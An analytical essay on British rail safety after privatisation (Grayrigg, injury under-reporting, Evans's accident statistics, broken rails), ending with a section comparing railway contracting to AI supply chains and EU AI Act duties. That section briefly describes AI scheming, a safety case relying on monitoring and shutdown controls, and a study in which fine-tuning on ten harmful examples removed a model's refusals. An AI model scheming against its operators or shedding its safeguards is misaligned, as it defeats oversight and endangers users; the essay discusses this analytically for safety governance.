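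The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment at Grayrigg* (2008) attributes the accident to three causes, all of them necessary. A bolted joint on one of the stretcher bars came undone. The points were also badly adjusted, with a gap of about 8 mm where the maintenance documents specified 1.5 mm. Once the joint had failed, the extra gap let one of the movable rails shift far enough for passing wheels to strike it, and the blows quickly broke the remaining bars and fastenings. Finally, nobody carried out the weekly inspection that should have found the damage.

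Network Rail had several chances to discover what was happening:

- **7 January.** Maintenance staff found that the fastenings on the joint had completely unwound, and replaced them.
- **12 February.** A train that measures clearances recorded the rails in positions indicating that wheels were hitting one of them. One stretcher bar must already have broken.
- **18 February.** The weekly inspection of the points did not take place.
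- **21 February.** Another measuring train took pictures in which the joints of a second stretcher bar were missing.

The supervisor who missed the inspection had originally planned only a supervisory inspection of a shorter stretch of line that Sunday. On the Monday before, he agreed to do the basic visual inspection on the same visit, which meant walking further north to include the points. During the week he forgot this, and on the Sunday he turned back before reaching them. SHP (2008), a health and safety magazine, attributes the missed inspection to limited access times. The two explanations are compatible, since limited access is a reason to combine two inspections in one visit.

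The same company employed this supervisor, owned the track and ran the measuring trains, so no contract separated him from the people who needed to know about the points. An inspection could still be missed because one person forgot it, as nobody checked in time that he had covered the whole distance. In December 2007 the regulator ordered Network Rail to improve how it planned and monitored these inspections.

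Employing the maintenance workers directly also had not given the company full knowledge of its assets. In 2004 it had promised "complete visibility" of their condition. Yet according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, it had no systematic overview of how the individual parts of its points performed, and did not record when staff tightened the fastenings. Investigators therefore could not tell whether the joint had been sound for years or whether maintenance workers had regularly tightened it without anyone realising that this was necessary.

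The design had been widely used for over 35 years, and Network Rail had about 13,500 switches of this type. Investigators concluded that ordinary trains could load the joint beyond its design limits, so safety depended heavily on regular inspection and maintenance. Network Rail did not fully understand this and believed the risk was low and under control. It also lacked clear standards for adjusting the points, which helps explain the 8 mm gap.

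This closely resembles what the HSE had found at Potters Bar. Its investigation had led to a recommendation that Network Rail manage and maintain its points according to their risk, but SHP reports that Network Rail did not treat this as a priority. Bringing the workforce in-house removed the difficulty of passing the lesson to a contractor, but Network Rail still had to decide that the lesson was important.

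The RMT union blamed funding cuts, unrealistic workloads and a "contract culture" left by the private firms. That culture may have played a part, since most of the workers had come from contractors and the points dated from 2001. But Network Rail had employed the workforce for more than two and a half years and was responsible for the standards for adjusting points.

Network Rail accepted responsibility for the Grayrigg derailment without a long dispute, partly because the new structure left no contractor to blame. Families did not have to wait two years for an admission, as they had after Potters Bar, and the company could start checking similar points throughout the network. It found others in the early stages of the same deterioration, though none as bad.

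The investigators credited the train's strong bodyshell and laminated windows with preventing worse injuries at Grayrigg. Neither had anything to do with the maintenance arrangements, so the smaller number of deaths should not count as further evidence in favour of the new structure.

### Injuries that nobody reported

Network Rail's knowledge of its own railway also depended on whether people felt able to report bad news. In 2010 the Unite union claimed that managers were encouraging contractors not to report accidents that kept people off work for more than three days. Network Rail asked RSSB to investigate. According to Prior's *Contractors scared of reporting rail accidents*, RSSB's report, published in January 2011, found that staff and contractors had failed to report 34% of these injuries since 2005.

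If 34 out of every 100 injuries went unreported, the true number was about one and a half times the recorded one. Some people had misunderstood the reporting rules, while others feared the consequences of reporting an accident. RSSB found no link between the under-reporting and executives' bonuses.

Fear of losing work is easy to understand in a contractor, but it is more surprising that Network Rail's own employees were afraid too, since one of the hopes for a permanent workforce was a stronger safety culture. The company may have added to the problem. By 2005 it had introduced its Safety 365 campaign, which set maintenance teams what it called tough targets for days without an accident. Such a target gives a team close to reaching it an obvious reason not to report a sprained back, although the timing does not prove that the campaign caused the under-reporting.

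These were injuries to workers, not defects in the track, and somebody who hides an injury may still report a loose bolt. But a supervisor who realises afterwards that he missed part of an inspection has to admit the mistake before anyone can correct it, and he is less likely to do so in an organisation where people fear reporting injuries.

### Towards Great British Railways

Taking back maintenance made one organisation responsible again for both owning and maintaining the track, but other companies still ran the trains. The government now plans to create a public body called Great British Railways, with Network Rail at its core, to run both the infrastructure and most passenger services. Network Rail has counted as part of the public sector since 2014, and the government has been taking the passenger operators into public ownership.

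The new body does not yet exist in its final form. The government introduced the Railways Bill in the House of Commons on 5 November 2025 and, after the Commons committee stage, reintroduced it in the new session on 14 May 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Railways Bill*). By July the bill had reached the House of Lords, where a committee warned that some of the powers it would give ministers were too wide (Rail Technology Magazine, *Lords Committee Warns Railways Bill Powers Are "Wider Than Necessary"*, 2026). The government was still amending it on 9 November, when it added protection for veterans' fare discounts (Department for Transport, *Railways Bill veterans and service personnel amendment*, 2026). The new body's headquarters in Derby should be ready by spring 2029 (Department for Transport, *Great British Railways takes shape as HQ and apprenticeship scheme confirmed*, 2026).

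For track safety, the most relevant change would be to the relationship between the engineers and the people running the trains. Railtrack had to consider compensating another company whenever it slowed an express. Inside one organisation, as at British Rail, someone with authority over both sides could decide whether to slow trains. That person would also have to answer to passengers and ministers for delays, so engineers would still need the standing to insist on a speed restriction.

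## Whether the divided railway was less safe

The government is now reuniting much of the railway it divided in 1994, but this does not prove that the division caused more deaths. Finding out requires an estimate of how many accidents there would have been if British Rail had continued, to compare with the number that happened.

The main study of this question is *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007). Evans, a professor of transport risk at Imperial College London, examined almost every fatal railway accident from 1967 to 2003, along with the most important non-fatal train accidents. He found fewer accidents of every class after privatisation than he would have expected from British Rail's record, and concluded that there was "no evidence that privatisation caused railway safety to deteriorate".

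### British Rail's trend as the yardstick

Evans measures accidents per train-kilometre (one train travelling one kilometre), because a busier railway would have more accidents even if each journey were just as safe. He assumes that fatal accidents happen at random, around an average that changes by a steady percentage each year. The expected number in year t is

a × k × e^(bt),

where k is the distance trains ran that year, a sets the general level of risk and b is the yearly rate of change. He fitted a and b to the British Rail years, 1967 to 1993, and ran the curve on from 1994 using the actual traffic. The result is the number of accidents British Rail would have had if it had kept improving at its old rate.

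*The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) gives the figures for two kinds of fatal accident. Train accidents are collisions, derailments and overruns, such as a train hitting the buffers. Personal accidents include a train striking a passenger or someone working on the track.

| | Fatal train accidents | Fatal personal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Number, 1967–93 | 71 | 1,748 |
| Trend per train-km before 1994 | −5.0% a year | −3.6% a year |
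| Expected, 1994–2003 | 10.8 | 319 |
| Observed, 1994–2003 | 9 | 209 |
| Difference (standard error) | −1.8 (5.0) | −110 (26) |

The number of deaths in train accidents looks worse. The nine accidents killed 59 people, 31 of them at Ladbroke Grove. At the long-run average of about four deaths per accident, 10.8 accidents would have killed about 43. Evans sees no reason to attribute the severity of Ladbroke Grove to privatisation.

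He also estimated that about 150 people had probably survived who would have died if the old trends had continued, according to BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007). Few of them can have been passengers saved from derailments, since train accidents killed more people than expected. Most would probably otherwise have been hit by a train.

The comparison starts in 1994, when the railway was divided, and three of the nine train accidents happened before British Rail sold any of its maintenance companies. The comparison therefore tests the effect of dividing the railway at least as much as that of selling it.

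Whether the yardstick is fair depends on how steadily British Rail had really been improving. Evans (2020), in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's main line railways*, gives the rates in five-year periods and continues them to the end of 2019:

| Years | Fatal train accidents | Per billion train-km |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–71 | 25 | 11.1 |
| 1972–76 | 14 | 6.4 |
| 1977–81 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1982–86 | 11 | 5.5 |
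| 1987–91 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1992–96 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 1997–2001 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 2002–06 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2007–11 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2012–19 | 0 | 0 |

British Rail made most of its progress before 1977, and the rate then hardly changed until the early 1990s. Assuming that the rate would have kept falling by 5% a year was, if anything, generous to British Rail.

Across the European Union, the rate of fatal train accidents fell by 6.3% a year between 1990 and 2009. Using that rate for Britain from 1994 onwards lowers the expected number of fatal accidents only from 10.8 to about 10, which is still more than nine. The European rate is relevant because a critic could argue that safety technology was getting better everywhere, so British Rail's safety might have started improving faster again. As Kemp points out, other member states had not broken up their railways nearly as much as Britain had.

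### Why nine accidents settle so little

The comparison's weakness is its large standard error. A range of about two standard errors either side of −1.8 runs from roughly 12 fewer fatal accidents in ten years to 8 more than British Rail would have had. These figures can't rule out eight extra accidents, which would have been terrible.

Evans calls his results strong evidence that privatisation did not make the railway more dangerous, though he does not claim that it made the railway safer. His description seems right for personal accidents, because the shortfall is more than four standard errors. But personal accidents have little to do with the condition of the rails, and he overstates the evidence on train accidents.

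Death counts are even harder to interpret than accident counts. Of the 81 fatal train accidents between 1967 and 2019, 37 killed one person each, while the five worst caused 138 of the 321 deaths. *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (Evans, 2000) mainly covered accidents up to 1997. Between the paper's completion and its publication, the Ladbroke Grove collision killed far more people than any previous British accident involving modern rolling stock.

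A long run without fatal accidents can mislead too. Nobody died in a train accident of this kind in Britain between Grayrigg in 2007 and a derailment at Carmont in 2020. RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* warns that those 13 years were no reason for complacency, because the potential for a serious accident remained. A collision at Talerddig killed a passenger in October 2024. On 19 June 2026 a train passed a red signal and ran into a stationary one south of Bedford, killing its driver and injuring more than 160 passengers (Railnews, *Bedford crash train had passed red signal*, 2026).

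At the end of 2019, Evans put the average at 0.17 fatal train accidents a year, or about one in the six and a half years to June 2026, but there were three. If his rate was right and did not change, three or more would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so the three accidents do not refute his estimate. But the industry's risk model has always produced higher figures than his. It is based on about 130 kinds of accidental event, including many that killed nobody, and its estimate for 2016 was 2.3 deaths a year in train accidents, compared with his 0.9.

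The small number of accidents also limits international comparisons. Evans told the transport safety group PACTS that Ireland, which had not had a fatal train accident since 1991, had a very low but very uncertain estimated rate.

There is also little independent research. Evans describes two large reviews. Elvik (2006) found 25 usable studies of deregulation and safety in transport, two of them about railways. Egan and colleagues (2007) searched 13,359 titles on privatisation in all industries and found 11 usable studies, one of them about railways. Evans wrote the British railway study in both reviews. He also drafted an international review for the OECD, which found no evidence that restructuring railways had harmed safety. These publications agree about Britain largely because they use the same research.

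### How the track could get worse while accidents fell

Most fatal train accidents have causes other than bad track. In the European Union, Norway and Switzerland, failures of infrastructure, track or points caused 9 of the 86 fatal train accidents with a known cause in 1990–99 and 14 of the 81 in 2000–10, according to Evans. Such accidents thus appear to have become more common, even though the total number of fatal train accidents, including those of unknown cause, fell from 126 to 98. Some of the increase may reflect better records, because the number of accidents of unknown cause fell from 40 to 17.

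The same thing could have happened in Britain without showing up in the total. Suppose that British Rail's expected 10.8 accidents had the European mix of causes from the 1990s. About 1.1 would then have come from track and infrastructure and 9.7 from everything else. If dividing the railway doubled the first kind of risk, while other improvements cut the rest by a fifth, the expected total would be

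2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 9.7 ≈ 10.0.

The railway would look slightly safer than British Rail even though its track had become twice as dangerous.

In fact there were nine accidents, and two of them, Hatfield and Potters Bar, were caused by track defects. This is very weak evidence that track risk doubled, even though it resembles the made-up example. If the risk had doubled, to an average of 2.2 track accidents a decade, the chance of exactly two would be 27%. If it had stayed at 1.1, the chance would still be 20%.

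Evans lists only three fatal train accidents in Britain between Ladbroke Grove and the end of 2019, at Hatfield, Potters Bar and Grayrigg, and a failure of the rails or points caused all three. If about one accident in six normally had such a cause, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 216.

That figure exaggerates the case, because starting the count just after Ladbroke Grove is a choice made with knowledge of the accidents that followed. Britain was also fitting the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes a train automatically if it passes a red signal. Evans estimated the average number of deaths in train accidents in 2003 at 2.5 a year with this system and 4.1 without it. Once accidents caused by passing red signals became rarer, track failures would make up a larger share of the remainder even if the track was no worse. Grayrigg happened after Network Rail had taken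 maintenance in-house, so it is poor evidence against contractors.

### The broken-rail record

Broken rails are common enough to give a much clearer answer. According to Hazell, there were around 670 in 1994, when Railtrack took over, and 952 in 1999/2000. If breaks happen independently, two such counts would typically differ by about 40 through chance alone. These differed by about 280, so chance doesn't explain the increase.

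Extra traffic explains some of it. Trains ran about 16% further in 1997–2001 than in 1992–96, on the distances that Evans gives, while the number of breaks rose by 42%. Breaks per train-kilometre therefore rose by something like

1.42 ÷ 1.16 − 1 ≈ 22%.

This is approximate, since the traffic figures cover five-year periods and are not adjusted for the weight of the trains. It is still a clear deterioration during the years when Evans found fewer fatal accidents than expected. But breaks had been rising since 1989, well before the railway was divided.

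The number of broken rails later fell by much more than it had risen. Hazell counts 68 in 2021/22, and Rail Engineer's *Adhere & V/T SIC* reported that the year to March 2024 would probably end with about 60, a record low. Britain has about 64,000 km of rail. If that length has stayed about the same, there was one break per 67 km in 1999/2000 and about one per 1,070 km in 2023/24.

The count covers only one kind of track failure, so it excludes others such as the loose nuts on a set of points at Potters Bar. The records of why rails broke before Hatfield are also unreliable. According to Hazell, engineers blamed many breaks on tache ovale defects, which grow from tiny impurities inside the steel. But rail steel contained very few impurities by then, and a break caused by rolling contact fatigue looks much the same to an untrained eye. Many of the breaks were probably early cases of rolling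 contact fatigue, the problem at Hatfield.

### What else changed

The fall from 952 to about 60 cannot be attributed to getting rid of Railtrack and its contractors, because too many other things changed.

Money is the biggest of them. Kemp writes that Network Rail replaced and ground rails, and renewed the ballast under them, more intensively than British Rail or Railtrack had, but that this took heavy investment in machinery and a 200% increase in subsidy, to three times its earlier level. His figure comes from a government chart of support for the whole industry, so only part of the money can have gone into the track. But a railway with that much more public money ought to have better rails, whether or not it employs its own inspectors.

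Kemp thinks the original plan for the infrastructure could never have paid for the necessary maintenance. If so, the way the government privatised the railway caused the shortage of money. But a government could also have underfunded an undivided British Rail, so this is an argument against the budget more than against the division.

Rail maintenance also changed. In the late 1990s Railtrack had one grinding machine, which was in Britain for only part of the year, and no policy on using it. Earlier machines typically ground one to four miles of rail in a shift. After Hatfield, Railtrack invested in new ones that could grind more than 20 miles, according to Hazell. It also began a huge programme of replacing rails, although cracks came back in the new rail at some sites.

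Inspection improved too. At the end of British Rail, a single ultrasonic test train covered the whole network at 40 mph. Network Rail later had four, with equipment that covers more of the rail head, including the edges that the old probes missed. Eddy current sensors, which use magnetic fields, now measure the length of cracks inside the rail, and cameras on another train scan for visible defects at up to 125 mph. Far fewer cracks now become breaks, but *Rail Engineer* reports that the railway still finds over 30,000 rail defects a year, of which about 50 a month are serious enough to close the line or require a severe speed limit.

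Some of the increase in broken rails in the 1990s would probably have happened under any owner, because of new trains. Hazell explains that older trains wore away the surface of the rail, and tiny cracks with it. Newer trains were designed to be gentle on track, which let the cracks grow. British Rail, which ran both the trains and the rails, would have had more reason than Railtrack to notice the connection, though it had overlooked the problem in its own train specifications.

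Bringing the contractors' maintenance staff in-house may have helped to sustain the improvement, but it cannot have started it, because contractors were still maintaining most of the network at the start of 2004. In 2000 Railtrack began installing more equipment to detect damaging wheels, and in 2001/02 it required its contractors to introduce better ultrasonic equipment. The extra grinding and rail replacement also started under Railtrack.

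### How far the division was to blame

Wolmar objected to Evans's conclusion in 2007, telling the BBC that the sell-off had contributed to crashes. The two claims could both be true. If dividing the railway helped cause the Hatfield derailment but other changes prevented two or three accidents elsewhere, a count of all accidents would still show an improvement. Equally, a convincing account of how several companies failed to replace one rail does not establish that British Rail would have had a safer decade.

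Evans's work makes it hard to argue that privatisation made the railway as a whole much more dangerous. Personal accidents fell sharply, and the rate of train accidents fell further than British Rail's trend. Japan, where there is more data, offers some support. In the 20 years after it privatised its national railway in 1987, it had 331 train accidents against an expected 452. The margin of error is wide there too, and Evans warns against comparing the two countries' figures directly because they cover different kinds of accident.

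Rail breaks per train-kilometre rose after 1994, while Railtrack was cutting back on grinding. A broken rail seldom kills anyone, so hundreds of extra breaks could occur without affecting the accident statistics until a rail broke under an express on a curve. Critics of the divided railway have the better evidence that the condition of the rails got worse, but much less evidence that the division was the reason.

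American experience suggests that a shortage of money and heavier vehicles can make track less safe even without privatisation. The main American railways had always been private companies. In the 1960s they ran short of money and neglected their track, just as heavier freight wagons were coming into use, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply. Evans takes this from work by Savage, who found that safety improved after the government gave the companies more freedom over prices and traffic and their finances recovered. The American safety regulator also gained stronger powers in the same period, so the companies' better finances may not explain all of the improvement.

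### A comparison that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of who employs the maintenance staff, a researcher would have to compare similar stretches of line that had the same trains, budget and equipment and differed only in whether contractors or the owner's own staff maintained them. The study would measure defects and breaks per train-kilometre, since fatal accidents are far too rare to compare. Network Rail's abandoned plan to maintain three areas itself and leave the rest to contractors could have provided something close to this comparison.

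Researchers could still try to use the transfers, because the areas moved in-house at different times. If contracting was the problem, defects should have started to fall earlier in the areas that moved first. But track condition changes slowly, and a gap of about a year is probably too short to show much. Comparing the 1990s would be harder still because, according to Hazell, each contractor kept its own records of rail defects, and some reported individual cracks while others reported clusters or the length of rail affected.

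Such a comparison would also not test the separation of track from trains, which has lasted much longer. In his *Chief Inspector's review*, Richard Hines, the chief inspector of railways, still sees "longstanding weaknesses at organisational interfaces". In-house maintenance has its own failures. After a freight train derailed at Audenshaw in September 2024, the regulator, ORR, found shortcomings in how Network Rail had maintained the track.

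The effect of spending may be easier to observe, because Network Rail is cutting its renewals while it remains in charge of the track. Railway-News' *ORR Network Rail improves efficiency but must keep renewals high* reports that inflation has reduced renewals in England and Wales to 83% of the original plan. If the condition of the rails gets worse over the next few years, neither contractors nor a change of owner will explain it. The number of broken rails would be slow to show the change, because there are only about 60 a year and chance moves the count by around eight, so a 10% increase could not be told apart from chance. The 30,000 recorded defects would be a better guide, provided Network Rail keeps looking for them as hard as it does now.

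## Safety claims for AI systems built and run by several companies

A company that deploys an AI system often depends on other firms for most of it, as Railtrack depended on contractors to inspect and replace its rails. The separate organisations that train, adapt, host, connect and deploy the system make up its AI supply chain. A developer may claim that its model is safe when a company it does not control does part of the work that keeps the model safe.

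### What each company can see and change

A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants may start with a general-purpose model from a developer such as OpenAI. The firm or a specialist may then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. The model probably runs on a cloud company's computers, and the software may also search the web or somebody else's database. The employers who use the software to choose whom to interview are called deployers.

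| Company | What it can usually see | What it can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model | The model, and often who may use it |
| Company that adapts the model | Its own training data and tests | The model's behaviour, through training, instructions or filters |
| Cloud host | Which customers use which models | Access, and the versions and extra tools on offer |
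| Supplier of tools or data | Requests to its own service | What that service returns |
| Deployer | Its own users, settings and complaints | How people use the system, and whether it stays on |

Arrangements vary, but *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes the same general limit on each party, which can usually see and control only what it manages itself. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses 2023 work by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, who call the limit of a company's view along the supply chain its "accountability horizon". Also in 2023, David Widder and Dawn Nafus described how building AI in separate modules encourages developers to feel responsible only for their own modules.

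A company may not have a contract with every firm it relies on. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a customer that uses a model through a cloud platform. The customer has a contract with the platform, but perhaps not with the model's developer or the supplier of the fine-tuning data. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, may connect to an outside web service only once they are running, so the service's owner may not know that a high-risk system depends on it.

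*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a July 2026 paper, says the user at the end of the chain may not hear about a risk because a supplier may keep it quiet for commercial reasons or may not know about it. The paper adds that a risk may arise only when two companies' products work together, so that neither company could have found it alone.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses AI systems from two vendors. One system estimates how risky an operation will be for each patient. The other monitors patients' vital signs after the operation, and raises the alarm sooner for those the first system rated as high-risk. The first vendor then updates its system, which becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Because its ratings now mean something slightly different, the alarm system may get worse at detecting patients in danger, even though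 nobody has changed it.

Each vendor could have a good safety document for its own product. This is similar to Kemp's account of the cracked rails, in which designers made changes that were reasonable for the trains but damaging to somebody else's track.

Adapting a model can also undo its developer's safety work. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with harmful requests it would previously have refused. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its safeguards, but less. That model is now very old, and developers may have become better at preventing this, but a developer's test results still apply only to the version it tested.

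### A safety case that stopped at the company door

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to build one company's safety case on another's. For 12 weeks a team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional firm whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wanted an AI coding agent to write software for the robots.

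The agent was based on Gemini 2.5, an older Google DeepMind model. The model's published safety case covered scheming, in which an AI system secretly works towards aims its operators do not share. Google DeepMind argued that the model was not good enough at acting stealthily or understanding its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming.

RobotCorp could not reuse Google DeepMind's argument unchanged, because it covered use inside Google, where Google DeepMind could make assumptions about how well people oversaw the model. As Barrett and colleagues put it, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The team at first kept an assumption about oversight from the original safety case, then withdrew it for lack of evidence.

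The two companies also meant different things by "safe". Google DeepMind had ruled out "severe harm" without defining it, and reviewers took the term to mean harm above $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. Objections to the original argument also remained unresolved, including some raised by its own authors. Barrett had led the review that raised others, so the exercise was not an independent second opinion on Google DeepMind's work.

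The team responded by making RobotCorp's own controls part of the argument. Only product developers would use the agent, RobotCorp would monitor the code it wrote, and staff would be able to shut down affected systems. The safety claim would last for three months. If Google DeepMind replaced the model with a newer version, the agent could not add code to the product until RobotCorp had checked it again.

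This still did not justify using the agent. One serious objection was that it might act faster than anyone could respond, however good the monitoring was. The team therefore considered whether to invest in better controls and more evidence, instead of whether to deploy the agent.

The exercise shows how a developer's claim can fail to cover a customer even when neither company has hidden anything. RobotCorp and its controls are hypothetical, so the exercise cannot show how often real companies misuse a supplier's safety case.

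Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply safety cases for their models as components, with "safety application conditions" attached. These conditions would state the assumptions behind the safety claim and what the customer must do to keep it true. The idea comes from other safety-critical industries, and they cite the railway standard EN 50129, among others. They also want developers to describe how a model can fail and to tie their test results to an identified version of it. They say developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide such safety cases.

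### A filter that somebody else has to run

Application conditions would set out what the customer had to do, but somebody would still have to check that the customer was doing it. The comparison with Railtrack in the following invented example is an inference; Barrett and colleagues do not make it.

A developer sells access to a model that is good at chemistry. It claims the model is safe to offer to the public if the deployer runs a filter to block dangerous requests and has people review suspicious conversations quickly enough to step in. A laboratory supplier agrees to these conditions and launches an assistant for its customers.

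Suppose that users make 10,000 dangerous requests a year, that the filter blocks 95% of them, and that reviewers stop 90% of the rest in time. The number that get through is

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 50.

Customers then complain that the filter blocks legitimate questions, so the supplier loosens it until it catches only 80%. The reviewers now have four times as many dangerous conversations to find, fall behind, and stop only half. The number becomes

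10,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 1,000.

That is 20 times as many, although the model is the same. If the developer reran its own tests, it would get the same results.

| | AI example | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Who claims it is safe | The developer, about a model it sells | Railtrack, about track it owned |
| What the claim depends on | The deployer runs the filter and reviews conversations | Contractors inspect and repair the track to Railtrack's standards |
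| What binds the other company | Terms of service or a contract | Maintenance contract and contractor assurance case |
| What would test the claim | Trial requests to the live service, and its records | Inspection of the track |
| Cost of being careful | Frustrated customers | Delayed trains |
| Protection until a repair | Switching off the risky functions | A temporary speed restriction |
| Who could impose it | The deployer, and perhaps the developer or host | Railtrack and, apparently, Balfour Beatty |

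Railtrack paid its contractors and could in principle replace a bad one, whereas the AI developer is paid by the deployer it needs to check. If it cuts off a careless deployer, it loses a customer. Its position is closer to Railtrack's when Railtrack judged the safety cases of the train operators, which were its customers.

The developer could ask the laboratory supplier for a document describing its filter and its reviewers. Like a contractor assurance case, this would show only what the supplier intended to do. The developer would still have to check that the supplier did it, which was also the weak step in Railtrack's argument. A useful check might take little effort, since the developer could send a few hundred harmless test requests that the filter should block and count how many reach the model.

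It may also be unclear who should stop the service when a safeguard fails. If an update breaks the filter and the repair will take two weeks, the supplier could switch off questions about hazardous substances, the developer could withdraw access to the model, and the cloud host could perhaps suspend the account. But the supplier may think that two weeks is not long, and the other two may assume that the supplier is dealing with it. If the repair is then postponed, the service will keep running with a known fault, much as trains kept running over the defective rail at Welham Green. The contract would need to specify which company must switch off the risky functions without waiting for the others to agree, and how soon it must do so.

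### Whether anyone is to blame

Much of the research on AI supply chains concerns what happens after something has gone wrong. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. Poor record-keeping makes this easier, because outsiders cannot trace where the failure began or who could have fixed it. *No One to Blame* (2026), which lists 20 themes in research on AI and accountability, counts gaps between organisations among the conditions under which accountability "cannot be achieved".

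Hatfield gives some reason to doubt the stronger claim. Each company had evidence against the other, yet the courts still held both responsible, although the Court of Appeal's criticism of the prosecution showed that divided responsibility made the blame harder to share out fairly. The case took almost five years and depended on inspection records and a broken rail that investigators could piece together. Investigators might have much less evidence if an AI company kept poor records.

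*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing responsibility among companies according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the chemistry example, the laboratory supplier would bear most of the blame for the loosened filter, but the developer would share the blame if it had known about the change and kept providing the model.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of an AI system does not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. This is a useful protection for small deployers, but it could also become an excuse. The House of Lords rejected a rather similar argument about control in the Octel case. A company that builds on somebody else's model can at least insist on conditions, or decide not to use it.

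### What EU law asks of each company

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is meant to settle some of this in advance. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. Each has a provider, the company that must make sure the system meets the Act's requirements.

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on the provider's duties, even if it knew little about how the chatbot worked.

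The original provider must therefore help the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that the original provider must, where relevant, supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. These are among the things RobotCorp needed. But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one.

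Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendments added AI models by name to the list of supplies covered and made breaches of both duties punishable by fines. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, that negotiators for the European Parliament wanted to extend the duties to developers of general-purpose models and punish breaches.

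A written agreement helps only if it has the right terms, and Article 25 does not require the developer to test the deployer's filter or specify which of them must switch off a dangerous function. Other articles require the provider to monitor a high-risk system after selling it and to report serious incidents, which would help. But Schnurr finds that a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider, and that the Act largely leaves out how companies should notify one another of changes. His papers had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, and he worries that heavy duties could discourage suppliers. Still, his hospital example shows that the gap he describes is a safety problem.

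None of Article 25 applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU says it postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

RobotCorp might get little help even then. The amendments moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the Act, including Article 25, does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the separate law on machinery, and the provisions it has to carry over include those on risk management and incident reporting but not Article 25. A maker of industrial robots may therefore have to negotiate for its supplier's information without being able to rely on that article.

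### What a model developer has to disclose

Article 53 covers developers of general-purpose models, whether or not anyone puts the models to a high-risk use. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the Omnibus did not suspend it. Developers must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

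Companies that build on the model get a different set of information. The minimum list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* includes a general description of the model and how to integrate it. Under Article 53, the information should also give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The list does not expressly include the evaluation results, so a deployer may have to accept the developer's summary of them.

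The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter has them fill in a standard form and pass some of the information to companies building on their models. The safety and security chapter covers only the models that pose the greatest risks. Developers of these models send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer true.

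This report is the closest thing in the EU rules to a railway safety case. Its account of when the explanation stops being true is similar to the application conditions that Barrett and colleagues want. But that account goes to the regulator, and the laboratory supplier would need it to know how important its filter was. The code has limited legal force. Under the Omnibus, following it does not create a presumption that a developer has complied with the law, and the Commission loses its power to formally approve such codes.

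A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version. Under the Commission's rough test, described in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), this happens if the modification uses at least a third of the computing power that went into the original. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the modifier then has duties only for its own changes.

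A modification can therefore make a model less safe while staying well below the threshold. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to weaken a model's safeguards, which took far less than a third of the computing power used in its original training. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether a small change has made a model less safe. If the result is a high-risk system, Article 25 may still cover the modifier once that article applies.

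Supervision is divided too. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose model and application come from the same company or group. If they come from different companies, the Commission supervises the model and a national authority generally supervises the system. The companies most likely to disagree about who controls a risk may therefore answer to different authorities. It is also unclear where the cloud platforms between these companies fit, because CERRE (2025), the think tank that published Schnurr's papers, says the Act "barely contemplates" such intermediaries.

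### Where the parallel breaks down

AI has no general equivalent of Railtrack's legal role as infrastructure controller. The provider of a high-risk system comes closest, but many uses of AI are not high-risk, and the provider may have no power over the model its system is built on. Railtrack could have sent an engineer to inspect any rail on its network, whereas a small company that buys access to a model cannot demand to see how the developer trained it and usually cannot negotiate on equal terms.

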